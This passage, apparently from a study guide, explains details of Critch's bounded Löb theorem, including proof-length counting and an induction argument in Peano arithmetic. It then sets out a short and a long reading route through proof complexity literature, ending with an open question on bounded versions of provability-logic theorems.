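The first is the step from an N-symbol proof of ∀k φ(k) to a proof of φ(K) for a particular number K. Critch adds two lines, one that introduces an abbreviation for φ and one that applies it to K. His total of 2N + lg K plus a constant includes the abbreviation both times it occurs, but not the formula it stands for. A careful count may therefore give a somewhat larger multiple of N, but this does not affect the theorem.

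The second is the phrase "after some bound", which introduces inequalities between f, g, h and the logarithmic terms. PA has to prove each inequality as a single statement about all large k. Critch's convention for computable functions is not enough for this, because it guarantees only that PA can calculate f(k) correctly for each particular k.

A simple example of what is missing is a proof in PA that |k|² ≤ k for every k ≥ 64, where |k| is the number of binary digits of k. A number with d digits is at least 2ᵈ⁻¹. For d = 7, the claim holds because 49 ≤ 64. Each further digit doubles 2ᵈ⁻¹ but multiplies d² by less than 2, so the claim follows by induction on d. The inequalities in the theorem have more terms, but the same method works when f(k) = k and the expansion function is polynomial.

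### A short route and a long one

The short route leads to a checked proof of the bounded Löb theorem.

1. In the first week, review the derivability conditions and Löb's proof, and read section 2 of Levine's survey.
2. In the second, read sections 2 and 3 of Pudlák's chapter and do the first exercise.
3. In the third, read Buss's slides and then Pudlák's section 6, and do the second exercise.
4. In the fourth, work through sections 2 to 5 of Critch's preprint with the third exercise.
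5. In the fifth, compare the result with appendices B and C of the paper by Duclaux and colleagues, and look up the corresponding theorems in Lean.

A reader with time left could replace the letters in the third exercise with numbers for one fixed calculus, which would be a first step on Levine's open problem about explicit bounds.

The long route is for research on proof complexity. It begins with chapters 1, 2 and 5 of Li's notes, followed by cut elimination and the witnessing theorem from Buss's handbook chapters. The witnessing theorem is worth proving in full at least once because many later results adapt its proof. Propositional logic comes next, with Pudlák's sections 8 to 10 and Krajíček's 2019 book. Oliveira's survey should then be readable, and it is a better source of research problems than the textbooks.

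Alexander Razborov began the general study of whether weak theories and propositional systems can prove circuit lower bounds. He showed, for example, that small-width DNF Resolution, which extends Resolution by allowing slightly more complex formulas as lines, has no efficient proofs of any superpolynomial lower bound for Boolean circuits. According to *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, researchers have also conjectured that Extended Frege has no efficient proofs of circuit lower bounds. Extended Frege is an ordinary textbook system with abbreviations, and Cook's translation turns PV proofs into Extended Frege proofs.

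Both routes lead to the question of whether all the theorems of the provability logic GL have versions for bounded proofs. Critch raised it at the end of his preprint and thought they might. Löb's theorem is the central case, but answering the question for agents such as PrudentBot may require better bounds on finite consistency.
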